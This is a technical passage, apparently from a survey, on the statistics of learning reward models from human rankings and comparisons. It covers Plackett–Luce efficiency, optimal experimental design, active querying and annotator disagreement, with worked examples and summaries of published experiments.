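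The full-likelihood bound does not improve with K because of the curvature of the likelihood. Two responses contribute to the curvature only at stages where both remain, so the curvature depends on the order the annotator chose. If the only response with unusual features is ranked first, the later choices provide no information about those features. A worst-case proof has to allow for this in every ranking. In pair splitting, every pair contributes regardless of the order.

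### Equal rewards, worked exactly

When all K responses have the same reward, every ranking is equally likely and we can calculate both variances exactly. For one ranking, let

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^K (\phi_k - \bar\phi)(\phi_k-\bar\phi)^\top,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector. The sum of $xx^\top$ over all pairs is then KS.

Start with the full likelihood. A choice among m remaining responses contributes the covariance of their features to the Fisher information. Averaged over which responses remain, this is (m−1)/m times S/(K−1). Adding up the stages from m = K down to m = 2 gives

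$$\mathcal I = cS, \qquad c = \frac{K - H_K}{K-1}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K,$$

so the variance factor per ranking is 1/c.

For pair splitting, each pair contributes $xx^\top/4$ to the second derivatives, a total of KS/4. The gradient at θ* weights each response's features by the number of responses ranked below it, minus the average (K−1)/2. These numbers are a random ordering of 0, 1, …, K−1, and the covariance of the gradient works out as K(K+1)S/12. The sandwich formula then gives a variance factor of

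$$\Big(\frac{4}{K}\Big)^2 \cdot \frac{K(K+1)}{12} = \frac{4(K+1)}{3K}.$$

Both variances are multiples of S⁻¹, so their ratio is the same in every direction, and it does not change when S differs between prompts. The efficiency of splitting, meaning the full-likelihood variance divided by the splitting variance, is $3K(K-1)/\big(4(K+1)(K-H_K)\big)$.

These results can also be expressed as a number of independent comparisons, each using a pair drawn at random from the same K responses. One ranking is equivalent to 2(K−H_K) such comparisons under the full likelihood and to 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) when it is split into pairs.

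| K | Pairs in a ranking | Worth with full likelihood | Worth with splitting | Efficiency of splitting | Variance understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 94% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 92% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 89% | 2.67 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 87.5% | 3.33 |
| Large | about K²/2 | about 2K | about 1.5K | 75% | about K/3 |

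A ranking of four is therefore worth about 3.8 comparisons, well below the six pairs it contains. It still makes good use of an annotator's reading time, since the same four responses shown as two separate pairs would give only two comparisons.

The last column shows what happens if an analyst splits the rankings and then treats the pairs as independent. The usual formula gives a variance factor of 4/K, which is too small by a factor of (K+1)/3. A nominal 95% interval would cover the truth about 87% of the time for K = 4 and 72% for K = 9. To correct this, the analyst can add up the residual terms within each ranking before computing the middle matrix of the sandwich formula:

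$$\hat G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j<k}\big(1-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,x_{ijk}\rangle)\big)\,x_{ijk},$$

where $x_{ijk}$ is the features of the response in place j minus those of the response in place k. The matrix Ĥ likewise sums the pairs within a ranking and averages over rankings. Resampling whole rankings in a bootstrap has the same effect.

Counting pairs after splitting also overstates coverage, because the difference vectors from one ranking span at most K−1 dimensions. With 4,096 features, 683 rankings of four responses produce 4,098 pairs, but Σ can have full rank only with at least 1,366 rankings.

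If rankings have different lengths, their weights also affect efficiency. With equal rewards, the best weight for each pair from a ranking of K responses is proportional to 1/(K+1). In a dataset where half the rankings have four responses and half have nine, with the same typical feature spread, weighting every pair equally is 94% as efficient as using the best weights. Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, so that all rankings count equally, is only 75% as efficient.

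Unequal rewards change these figures, but only modestly in the running example. If annotators rank all three of its responses, splitting is 96% efficient for a1 against a0, 94% for a2 against a0 and 98% for a1 against a2.

### What simulations and experiments found

Zhu and colleagues compared the two fits on simulated rankings with d = 3, K = 4 or 9, and n from 10 to 500. They drew the features and θ* from Gaussian distributions. Both errors shrank as n grew, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. This is consistent with the efficiencies, which imply that for equal rewards, splitting rankings into pairs should give a typical error 3% larger than the full likelihood's at K = 4 and 7% larger at K = 9.

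Differences this small are hard to detect in a trained policy. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to finishing a task. They trained reward models on the rankings with each loss, using three tasks, K = 3, 4 and 5, and five random seeds per setting. Splitting the rankings into pairs gave the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. The full likelihood's best result was 26% success against 7%, on pressing a button at K = 5, but the p-value of 0.045 rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple tests. Standard errors were as large as 22 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't have detected an efficiency loss of 4% to 8%.

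In the same experiment, policies trained on single pairs succeeded 55% of the time on average, while those trained on rankings of five with the full likelihood and the same number of queries succeeded 54% of the time. In theory, each ranking of five is worth more than five comparisons, so this result is a reason to be careful about the value of longer rankings. However, the gain could have been hidden by the use of neural network rewards, by rankings from the model that need not follow Plackett–Luce, or by noise from reinforcement learning.

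### A guarantee that improves with K

For years, error bounds for learning from rankings got worse as the rankings got longer. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists a bound from Zhu and colleagues that grows as K². It also lists one that grows as K³ from *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), which uses an optimal design to choose which sets to rank. Lee, Yi and Oh proved the first bound of this kind that shrinks as K grows.

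In their setting, a prompt arrives at random in each of T rounds. The algorithm picks a set $S_t$ of up to K responses to that prompt, and an annotator ranks them according to the Plackett–Luce model. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the policy that always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Its suboptimality, the expected true reward it loses relative to the best policy, is at most of order

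$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{1}{|S_t|}}$$

up to logarithms, plus a term that shrinks faster in T. If every set has K responses, this is d/√(KT), so quadrupling the set size halves the bound.

The proof relies on how the algorithm chooses its sets. The algorithm starts with the most uncertain pair of responses, where uncertainty means inverse-covariance length weighted by the choice probabilities. It then adds responses one at a time as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall, so large sets contain only responses that provide useful information.

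They also proved that no algorithm can do better than order d/(K√T), which is lower than their upper bound by a factor of √K. The equal-reward calculation suggests that the lower bound is the loose one. The information in a ranking grows in proportion to K, so errors should fall as 1/√K.

The leading term contains no exponential in B, unlike most earlier bounds, but the faster-shrinking term does. That term is of order $d^2e^{6B}/T$ for pair splitting and has an extra factor of K⁴ for the full likelihood. With d = 5, B = 1 and K = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term in the splitting bound exceeds the faster-shrinking one only after about 20 million rounds.

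Their synthetic experiment, also with d = 5, ran for 200 rounds with 100 possible responses, and the loss did fall as K rose from 2 to 10. At K = 5, the final suboptimality was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with splitting. The two versions differed in more than their likelihoods, so this gap doesn't by itself contradict the efficiency calculation. The algorithm takes one gradient step per choice with the full likelihood and one per pair with splitting, rather than refitting the model after every ranking, and the two versions also choose different sets of responses. Lee, Yi and Oh attribute the gap to the full-likelihood version's selection rule, which has to approximate an average over possible rankings. With random sets, the results were much closer, at 0.08 and 0.07.

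They then tested the splitting version on 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL and Nectar, two datasets of questions with several candidate answers. The features were 2,048-dimensional vectors from the language model Gemma 2B, and a separate reward model supplied the "true" rewards and the rankings. Ranking more responses per prompt, up to K = 7, again gave better policies. This confirms that the method works on realistic features, but because the rankings were simulated, the experiment did not test whether people's rankings are as informative.

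### Feedback that names only the winner

Some interfaces show several responses and ask only for the best. Saha and Gopalan studied this kind of feedback for M items with separate scores. Their goal is to find, with probability at least 1−δ, an item whose chance of beating the best item is above 1/2 − ε. The number of queries this takes is of order

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

whatever the size of the sets. Showing ten items at a time is no better than showing two, apart from constants and logarithms. If annotators instead rank their top m items, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match it up to logarithms.

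The equal-reward calculation explains both results. Naming only the winner gives just the first stage of the Plackett–Luce likelihood, which is worth 2(1 − 1/K) independent comparisons. This is 1.5 for K = 4 and 1.8 for K = 9, and is always below 2. Each further place in the ranking adds nearly as much, except near the bottom, where few responses remain. With nine responses, the top three places are worth 5.2 comparisons and the complete ranking is worth 12.3.

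So if annotators have already read nine responses, asking them to rank the top few is much more useful than asking only for the winner. However, Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options at once.

### Choosing between the two fits

If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the full likelihood is the better choice for large datasets. When all K responses have equal rewards, splitting each ranking into pairs requires about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9. The full likelihood takes little extra computation, since the reward model scores the same K responses either way.

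Splitting a ranking into pairs recovers θ* whenever each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, even if the pairs depend on one another, while the full likelihood requires the whole ranking to follow Plackett–Luce. This difference matters when responses are near-duplicates. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* warns that the benefit of ranking many items may be an artifact of the model, because a person is unlikely to judge several copies of the same two items independently.

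Suppose an annotator ranks two copies of response A and two copies of response B, and A's reward is higher by 1. Under Plackett–Luce, the copies of A and B would be mixed together in more than half of all rankings. A real annotator would probably decide once between A and B and keep the copies of each together. If they prefer A 73% of the time, every A–B pair has the right odds, so splitting the rankings into pairs gives an estimate that converges to the correct gap of 1. The estimate from the full likelihood converges to 1.21. Each ranking contains only one comparison's worth of information instead of 3.8. The sandwich variance accounts for this when it treats each ranking as one unit, but the Fisher information of the Plackett–Luce model doesn't.

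Careless ranking near the bottom biases both fits. If annotators in the running example chose the best response according to the model and then ordered the other two at random, a1 would rank above a0 66% of the time instead of 73%. If the first m choices follow the model, either fit still recovers θ* when it uses only the top m places. This means dropping the later factors from the full likelihood or, with splitting, dropping pairs in which both responses rank below place m.

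Developers can look for such problems by fitting one reward to the first choices and another to the later ones. Under Plackett–Luce, both fits converge to θ*, so a difference larger than sampling error means the model is wrong. If only the later choices are unreliable, truncating the rankings makes sense. If the whole ranking follows a different pattern, another ranking model may be more suitable. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models directly on rankings and top choices, using either a multinomial logit model, which underlies Plackett–Luce, or a version of the Mallows model, which is based on the order of the responses instead of numerical rewards. The error bounds for linear rewards don't apply to a Mallows model, because it has no θ* in the sense used here.

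## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Since the data covariance Σ doesn't depend on the labels, developers can use it to decide which pairs to compare. Suppose a developer has a pool of m candidate pairs with difference vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a budget of n labels. A design gives pair j a share $w_j$ of the labels, with the shares adding up to 1. The data covariance is then

$$\Sigma(w) = \sum_{j=1}^m w_j\, x_j x_j^\top.$$

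A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of Σ(w). The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det \Sigma(w)}$, so this design makes the ellipsoid as small as possible for a given data-norm bound. A G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest squared inverse-covariance length in the pool,

$$g(w) = \max_j\; x_j^\top \Sigma(w)^{-1} x_j,$$

which gives the best guarantee for the worst-covered pair.

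### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the pool spans the feature space, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal. The smallest possible value of g is then d, the number of features. At least one optimal design uses no more than d(d+1)/2 different pairs, however large the pool is.

Most of the proof is short. The derivative of log det Σ(w) with respect to $w_j$ is the squared length of $x_j$. In any dataset, the average of the squared lengths, weighted by the shares, is d, so the largest is at least d. If it were above d, moving some labels to that pair would raise the determinant, so at a D-optimal design the largest squared length is exactly d.

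An optimal design guarantees that the error on every pair in the pool is at most √d times the data-norm bound, but uniform sampling does not. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool of L questions in which only one carries information about a particular feature. For this pool, the paper's argument gives bounds on the worst squared error of order dL/n under uniform sampling and d²/n under the optimal design. With 10 features and 10,000 questions, these bounds differ by a factor of 1,000.

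### Computing a design

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds an approximately optimal design by repeatedly giving more labels to the worst-covered pair:

1. Start with shares that make Σ(w) invertible, such as equal shares for all pairs.
2. Compute the squared length of every pair in the pool and find the largest, g.
3. Stop if g is at most (1+ε)d, for a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, multiply all the shares by 1−α and add α to the share of the worst-covered pair, where α = (g−d)/(d(g−1)). This α raises the determinant the most.
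5. Update Σ(w)⁻¹ and return to step 2.

In the running example, the original data give a1 against a0 a share of 0.9, a2 against a0 a share of 0.1, and a1 against a2 nothing. The squared lengths of the three pairs are 1.1, 10 and 11.1. The first step moves 45% of the labels to a1 against a2, which lowers the largest squared length to 3.44. The second moves 30% to a2 against a0 and lowers it to 2.05. The shares are then 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, close to the optimum of one third each. With equal thirds,

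$$\Sigma = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and all three squared lengths are 2. Since d = 2, no other design can do better.

The error bound for a1 against a2 falls from 1.06 to 0.61. It would fall to 0.45 if the data-norm bound stayed at 0.32, but that bound rises to 0.43. It rises because a1 and a2 differ by a vector of length √2, so reward differences on the compared pairs can now reach 1.7 instead of 1.2, which lowers γ from 0.178 to 0.131. The large-sample standard error for a1 against a2 falls proportionally more than the error bound, from 0.22 to 0.094. The comparison of a1 with a0 becomes less accurate, and its standard error rises from 0.075 to 0.098.

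The shares must be converted to whole numbers of queries. Rounding each $n w_j$ up gives 334 queries per pair, or 1,002 in total. In general, rounding up adds less than one query for each pair used, so it adds at most d(d+1)/2 queries. This limit is 3 when d = 2, but 8.4 million when d = 4,096, far more than most labelling budgets. The developer can instead draw n pairs at random with probabilities $w_j$. Under the optimal design, no squared length exceeds d, which is the most favourable case for the matrix Chernoff bound, so the earlier figure of about 370,000 comparisons for 4,096 features applies to these draws.

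An optimal design may repeat the same pair hundreds of times. The repeated labels are independent only if they come from different people or at least from separate judgements. Concentrating labels on a few pairs also makes it harder to notice that the reward isn't linear, since d well-chosen pairs can determine θ but leave no data to test linearity.

### Guarantees for designs fixed in advance

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a pool of prompts with several responses each. Its algorithm, ODPO, computes a design with Frank–Wolfe, rounds it up, collects all the labels in one round and fits the reward once. It then picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The paper measures the algorithm's regret as the true reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool.

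They assume that θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1, so the regret can't exceed 2. If n is at least d² and g is within a factor of 1.5 of its minimum, then with probability at least 1−δ

$$\text{regret} \le 30\sqrt{\frac dn}\left(\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta) + d\log(1+4n)} + \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The printed theorem has a smaller logarithm because the proof uses the wrong power of λ for the determinant of λI. Apart from the logarithm, the bound is of order d/√n. Scheid and colleagues also prove that any method of choosing n pairs has regret of at least this order for some pool and some θ*. Another selection rule could have regret of a smaller order on a particular pool, but not on every pool.

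The constant is much too large for planning. With 16 features and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the trivial value of 2 only after about 920,000 labels. The proof uses an inequality designed for adaptive queries, which ODPO doesn't need because it chooses every pair before seeing a label. The explicit fixed-design bound for maximum likelihood applies directly if the fit is restricted to parameter vectors of length at most 1. That bound falls below 2 at about 4,900 labels.

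Such a guarantee depends on knowing the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues give an example where prompts arrive one at a time, and the responses to every prompt but the last differ only in one direction, while the responses to the last differ only in another. No algorithm can prepare for the last prompt, so the worst-case regret stays above a constant however many prompts came before it. Guarantees for prompts that arrive over time therefore need a further assumption, for example that the prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

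When annotators rank lists, the design has to choose among lists instead of pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues generalize the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to this case. Each list contributes the sum of $xx^\top$ over its pairs, and the best worst-case total of squared lengths within a list is again d. Their algorithm, Dope, samples lists from the optimal design and fits the Plackett–Luce likelihood. With probability at least 1−δ, the total squared error over the pairs in any list of K responses is of order

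$$\frac{K^6\,(d^2 + d\log(1/\delta))}{n}.$$

The K⁶ comes largely from Zhu and colleagues' loose bound for full rankings. With pair splitting and its repaired bound, the bound on the total squared error over a list's pairs is about (K−1)d²/(4γ²n) for even K, ignoring the terms with δ. A list contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the bound on the average squared error per pair falls as K rises. Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the expected number of pairs that the fitted reward orders wrongly. Each pair with a true reward gap Δ adds at most $\exp(d - \Delta^2 n/(CK^4 d))$ to this number, for some constant C, so pairs with small gaps need many more rankings than pairs with large gaps.

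If annotators can rank any K of N responses, the number of possible lists quickly becomes too large for step 2 of Frank–Wolfe. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 of 100 responses. DopeWolfe, an algorithm by Thekumparampil and colleagues, examines only a random sample of R lists at each step. It computes the squared length of each of the 4,950 pairs once, then scores a list by adding up the squared lengths of its pairs.

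DopeWolfe needs on the order of (1/ε) × (number of possible lists / R) steps to get within ε of the best log determinant. With 17 trillion lists and R = 100,000, the second factor is 170 million. This bound is pessimistic because it is derived as if a step achieves nothing unless the single best list is in the sample. In practice, Thekumparampil and colleagues found that about 100 steps were usually enough, which took under three minutes on a large server for a problem with 161,700 lists.

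### The information in a query depends on the unknown reward

The designs so far treat every label as equally noisy. In a logistic model, one label on a pair with difference vector x contributes $\sigma'(\langle\theta^*, x\rangle)\,xx^\top$ to the Fisher information. The slope σ' depends on θ*, the unknown parameter we are collecting labels to estimate.

When pairs have difference vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length, the information a label provides about that direction is proportional to z²σ'(z), where z is the true reward difference. This peaks at z = 2.4, where annotators choose the better response 92% of the time. Pairs with a smaller gap have less predictable labels, but their features differ too little, so the common rule of choosing the pair closest to 50–50 is not optimal. With a much larger gap, the label is nearly certain in advance. A pair with a gap of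 6 provides only a fifth as much information as one with a gap of 2.4, although a design that omits the factor σ'(z) would value it six times as highly.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the slopes when choosing the design and use their smallest value, γ, in the error bound. Scheid et al., Mukherjee et al. and Thekumparampil et al. all do this. Because all slopes lie between γ and 1/4, this design needs at most 1/(4γ) times as many labels as the best design for θ* to reach the same determinant. That factor is 2.4 if reward differences stay within ±2 and 14 if they stay within ±4.

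The actual loss can be much smaller. In the running example, the best design for the true θ* uses 29% of the labels to compare a1 with a0 and splits the rest evenly between the other two pairs. Splitting the labels equally among all three pairs needs only 0.2% more labels. If the rewards of a0, a1 and a2 were 0, 4 and 3.5, the best design would compare a2 with a0 and a1 equally often and never compare a1 with a0. The equal three-way split would then need 15% more labels.

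A locally optimal design is optimal for one assumed value of θ. To use one, developers can spend part of the budget on a pilot, fit θ, and compute the design with the slopes at the fitted value. They can also update the design after every label or batch of labels. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) proves that, under its conditions, a sequential version approaches the D-optimal design for θ* as the number of labels grows. The sequential version needs either an initial sample that covers the feature space or a temporary penalty that keeps the information matrix invertible.

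Evidence is mixed on whether estimating the slopes is worthwhile. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 5 features and 1,000 labels, the average parameter error was 1.48 when the selection rule used estimated slopes, 1.84 when it ignored them and 3.30 with random selection. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for pairs.

### Why adaptive queries need a different bound

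The proof of the maximum-likelihood bound treats the compared pairs as fixed, so that each label's noise has mean zero. This fails when the choice of a pair depends on earlier labels. Suppose a developer first compares a1 with a0, repeats the comparison if a1 loses, and otherwise compares a2 with a0. If the dataset compares a1 with a0 twice, a1 must have lost the first comparison, so its chance of winning that comparison, given the pairs, is 0% rather than 73%.

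What remains true is that each label has mean-zero noise given everything that came before it. The sum of noise terms is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved an inequality in 2011 that needs only this property. Let $V_i$ be the noise in label i, as before, and let Λ > 0 be a regularization constant. With probability at least 1−δ,

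$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n V_i x_i\Big\|^2_{(\Lambda I + n\Sigma)^{-1}} \le \frac14\Big(\log\det\big(I + n\Sigma/\Lambda\big) + 2\log(1/\delta)\Big)$$

for every n at once, so a developer can also stop whenever the results look precise enough. The fixed-design proof has $d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}$ where this inequality has the log determinant, which is at most $d\log(1 + nR^2/(d\Lambda))$ if no difference vector is longer than R.

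The error bound is therefore larger than the fixed-design bound by roughly a logarithmic factor, plus an error term from regularization. In the running example with equal thirds and Λ = 1, the noise bound is 20% larger than the fixed-design one. With 4,096 features, 50,000 comparisons, difference vectors of length 1 and Λ = 1, it can be 56% larger, so the same guarantee can require 2.4 times as many labels.

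A two-stage design can avoid this penalty. The developer uses the pilot labels only to choose the second-stage pairs, and fits the final reward only to the labels for those pairs. The original bound then applies, because the pairs are fixed before their labels are collected. Discarding a pilot of 10% of the labels increases the error by about 5%. Fitting to all the labels usually gives a better estimate, but a finite-sample guarantee for that estimate requires the martingale argument.

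### Paying only for uncertain labels

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) study a system that receives random prompts and can decide whether to request a label for each comparison. Their algorithm, APPO, requests a label only if the pair's inverse-covariance length exceeds a threshold Γ. This length is calculated from the total information collected so far, ΛI + nΣ, so it shrinks as labels accumulate.

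The threshold Γ limits the total number of labels. Each requested label multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by more than 1 + Γ², but the log determinant can grow only about as fast as d times a logarithm. The algorithm therefore requests at most order d/Γ² labels, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues set Γ in proportion to Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest nonzero reward gap between the best response to any prompt and another response to it. The number of labels is then at most of order d²/Δ² and the total regret at most of order d²/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many prompts arrive.

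This guarantee depends heavily on Δ, which the algorithm has to know in advance. For language models, Δ can be close to zero because many responses are almost equally good. Scheid and colleagues therefore avoid gap-based goals. Their regret bound doesn't require the algorithm to tell two nearly equal responses apart, since choosing the worse one loses little reward.

### Choosing the annotator too

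Annotators differ in how reliably they notice reward differences. Liu and colleagues give annotator j a reliability $\beta_j$, which can vary by topic, and multiply the true reward difference by it in the choice probability. A label on x then provides information

$$\beta_j^2\,\sigma'\big(\beta_j\langle\theta^*,x\rangle\big)\,xx^\top.$$

At each step, the algorithm selects the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the estimated information matrix. This is the combination with the largest value of $\beta_j^2\sigma'(\beta_j\langle\hat\theta,x\rangle)\,x^\top H^{-1}x$, where H is the information matrix for the data collected so far. It then collects the label and refits θ.

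A less reliable annotator can be more informative. For a reward difference of 3, an annotator with reliability 0.8 provides five times as much information as one with reliability 2. The more reliable annotator would almost always choose the better response, which confirms the order but reveals little about the size of the gap. This assumes that the reliabilities are known and that the logistic model is accurate when choices are nearly certain.

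### Tests against random selection

When simulated annotators follow the model, optimal designs usually do much better than random selection. Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with 5 answers each and 100 features. Dope needed 150 rankings to match the lowest error its closest competitor reached with 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, with 36 features, it needed 300 labels instead of 1,000. The questions and answers were real, but the labels came from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the real preferences.

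Thekumparampil and colleagues also tested DopeWolfe on real rankings of search results, using 1,024-dimensional embeddings. It ordered the results more accurately than random selection at every list size they tried. The rankings stayed the same across repeated queries, so the test covers real preferences but not the noise in human choices.

Results on language-model training are less clear. Ji and colleagues adapted their algorithm to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, ADPO, requests a label when the model's implied reward gap between two responses is small and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. With a 7-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 available comparisons, ADPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for DPO using all the labels.

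Despite its higher average, ADPO scored lower than DPO on three of the six benchmarks. It gained 3.6 points over DPO on TruthfulQA but lost 1.2 on the mathematics test GSM8K and 1.3 on the knowledge test MMLU, where it finished below the model it started from. Its advantage seems to come from the predicted labels. When Ji and colleagues left these out and trained only on collected labels, the average was at most 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.60 with about 36,000 labels and no selection. They didn't test random selection combined with predicted labels, so the experiment can't show that choosing uncertain pairs helped.

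Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test on PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. They fitted linear rewards to frozen 3,072-dimensional features from Gemma 7B with a budget of 5,000 labels. They measured accuracy on nine RewardBench tasks, with selection in batches of 50 and of 100, giving 18 comparisons with random selection. They also used each reward to pick one of several answers to each PRISM question and averaged the human scores of the chosen answers. One competing method was active preference optimization (APO) by Das and colleagues, which chooses pairs one after another to reduce the largest error in pairwise rankings.

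| Selection method | RewardBench results better than random | Mean human score, batches of 50 | Mean human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 17 of 18 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pairs only, ignoring slopes | 10 of 18 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Annotators only | 8 of 18 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only, with estimated slopes | 4 of 18 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO | 0 of 18 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Random | – | 68.7 | 69.3 |

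Choosing pairs and annotators together worked well, though it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points in human scores. Choosing pairs alone did not reliably help. The version with estimated slopes had clearly beaten the version without them in simulation, but it did worse than random selection in most comparisons.

A linear model with equally noisy labels can't explain this failure. Random selection from the pool gives an average squared length of about d, while an optimal design keeps every squared length at or below d, so the optimal design should do no worse on average. The sample may be too small. With 5,000 labels, fewer than two per feature, the unpenalized fit probably has no finite solution, which makes the estimated slopes unreliable, and the theorem about approaching the optimal design requires far more data. The reward may also not be linear in Gemma's features, in which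 case changing the mix of pairs changes what the fit converges to. The difference between RewardBench's tasks and PRISM's conversations may also contribute.

A developer can check for such problems cheaply by labelling a random subset of the pool alongside the designed queries. The random subset shows whether the design improves accuracy at the same number of labels and provides held-out comparisons that the selection rule hasn't distorted.

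## Fitting rewards when annotators disagree

The error bounds so far assume that all annotators share one parameter θ*. Suppose instead that half of them see a reward difference of 2 between two responses and the other half see no difference. The first half choose the better response 88% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so the pooled choice rate is 69%. As the number of labels grows, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels converges to the log odds of that rate, 0.80, rather than to the average reward difference of 1.

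The bias arises because the logistic function flattens out, so a very strong preference changes the choice rate little more than a fairly strong one. This can reverse a ranking. If 40% of annotators prefer A by a reward margin of 5 and 60% prefer B by a margin of 2, A's average reward is 0.8 higher. But annotators choose A only 47% of the time, so the pooled fit puts B ahead by 0.12.

In the running example, suppose half the annotators have θ = (2, 0) and half have θ = (0, 1), so the average is still (1, 0.5). The pooled fit converges to (0.80, 0.47), an error of 0.19 in the data norm. This is twice the typical sampling error at 1,000 comparisons.

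*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where pooling hides the disagreement completely. Half the population assigns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pooled choice rate is then 50%, so the fitted rewards are all equal and don't show that B is the compromise.

To avoid this bias, developers have to record who gave each label and let the reward vary between annotators. From here on, suppose that M annotators each give m comparisons, so n = Mm.

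### One reward, different reliability

The most restrictive option uses one θ* for all annotators and lets them differ only in the reliability $\beta_j$ introduced earlier, so the choice probability is $\sigma(\beta_j\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$. If the reliabilities are known, this is logistic regression on the difference vectors $\beta_j x$, and the maximum-likelihood bound applies to these rescaled vectors.

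Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from an annotator's characteristics u, such as age or gender. Their model is $\beta(u) = b_0(u) + \langle c, b(u)\rangle$, where $b_0$ and b are known functions and c is a vector of weights to estimate. The fixed part $b_0$ sets the unit of reward. Without it, doubling every reliability and halving θ would leave all choice probabilities unchanged. (The same problem occurs if $b_0$ is a linear combination of the functions in b.)

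The log-likelihood is concave in θ for fixed c and in c for fixed θ, but not in both together, so their algorithm alternates gradient steps on the two. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\|^2+\|c_T-c^*\|^2 \;\le\; \rho^T r_0^2 + \frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n}.$$

Here $r_0$ limits how far the starting point is from the truth, and ρ < 1 is the factor by which each round shrinks the squared optimization error. The term with n is the statistical error. The theorem treats the number of features as fixed and absorbs it into C, so the bound doesn't show how many comparisons 4,096 features would take. The theorem also requires a starting point near the truth and only weak coupling between the estimates of θ and c.

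Liu, Lu and Sun compute confidence intervals from the Fisher information for θ, minus the part lost to estimating c. They tested the intervals in a simulation with three reward weights and two reliability weights. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. The test was demanding because half the simulated annotators had negative reliability and tended to choose the worse response. Even with 600 comparisons, the average interval was 1.26 wide, while the true weights were all between 0.25 and 0.5.

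Their interval for the difference between two rewards needs a correction because both rewards use the same estimate of θ, so their errors are correlated. The interval adds the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that responses from different language models are independent. The correct variance uses the difference vector, as in the plug-in interval. In the original running example, a response with features (0.9, 0) is nearly identical to a1, and the standard error of their reward difference is 0.0075, but adding the variances gives 0.10. If two responses have opposite features, adding the variances makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √2.

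Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator takes little data. If θ* is known and reward differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, 100 comparisons from an annotator are enough to estimate a reliability near 1 with a standard error of about 0.22. But the model only allows annotators to agree more or less strongly with one shared ranking, or to reverse it, so it cannot describe a pair of annotators with θ = (2, 0) and θ = (0, 1).

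### A few clusters of annotators

A cluster model gives each of K groups its own reward. To fit it, one can assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward gives their labels the highest likelihood, refit each cluster's reward, and repeat. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse the exact maximizer of this likelihood, using k features learned beforehand from everyone's labels. Leaving out constants and the cost of learning those features, they bound the average reward an annotator loses under their cluster's policy by

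$$\frac1\gamma\left(\frac{kK\log(m/k)+\log(K/\delta)}{m}+D^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

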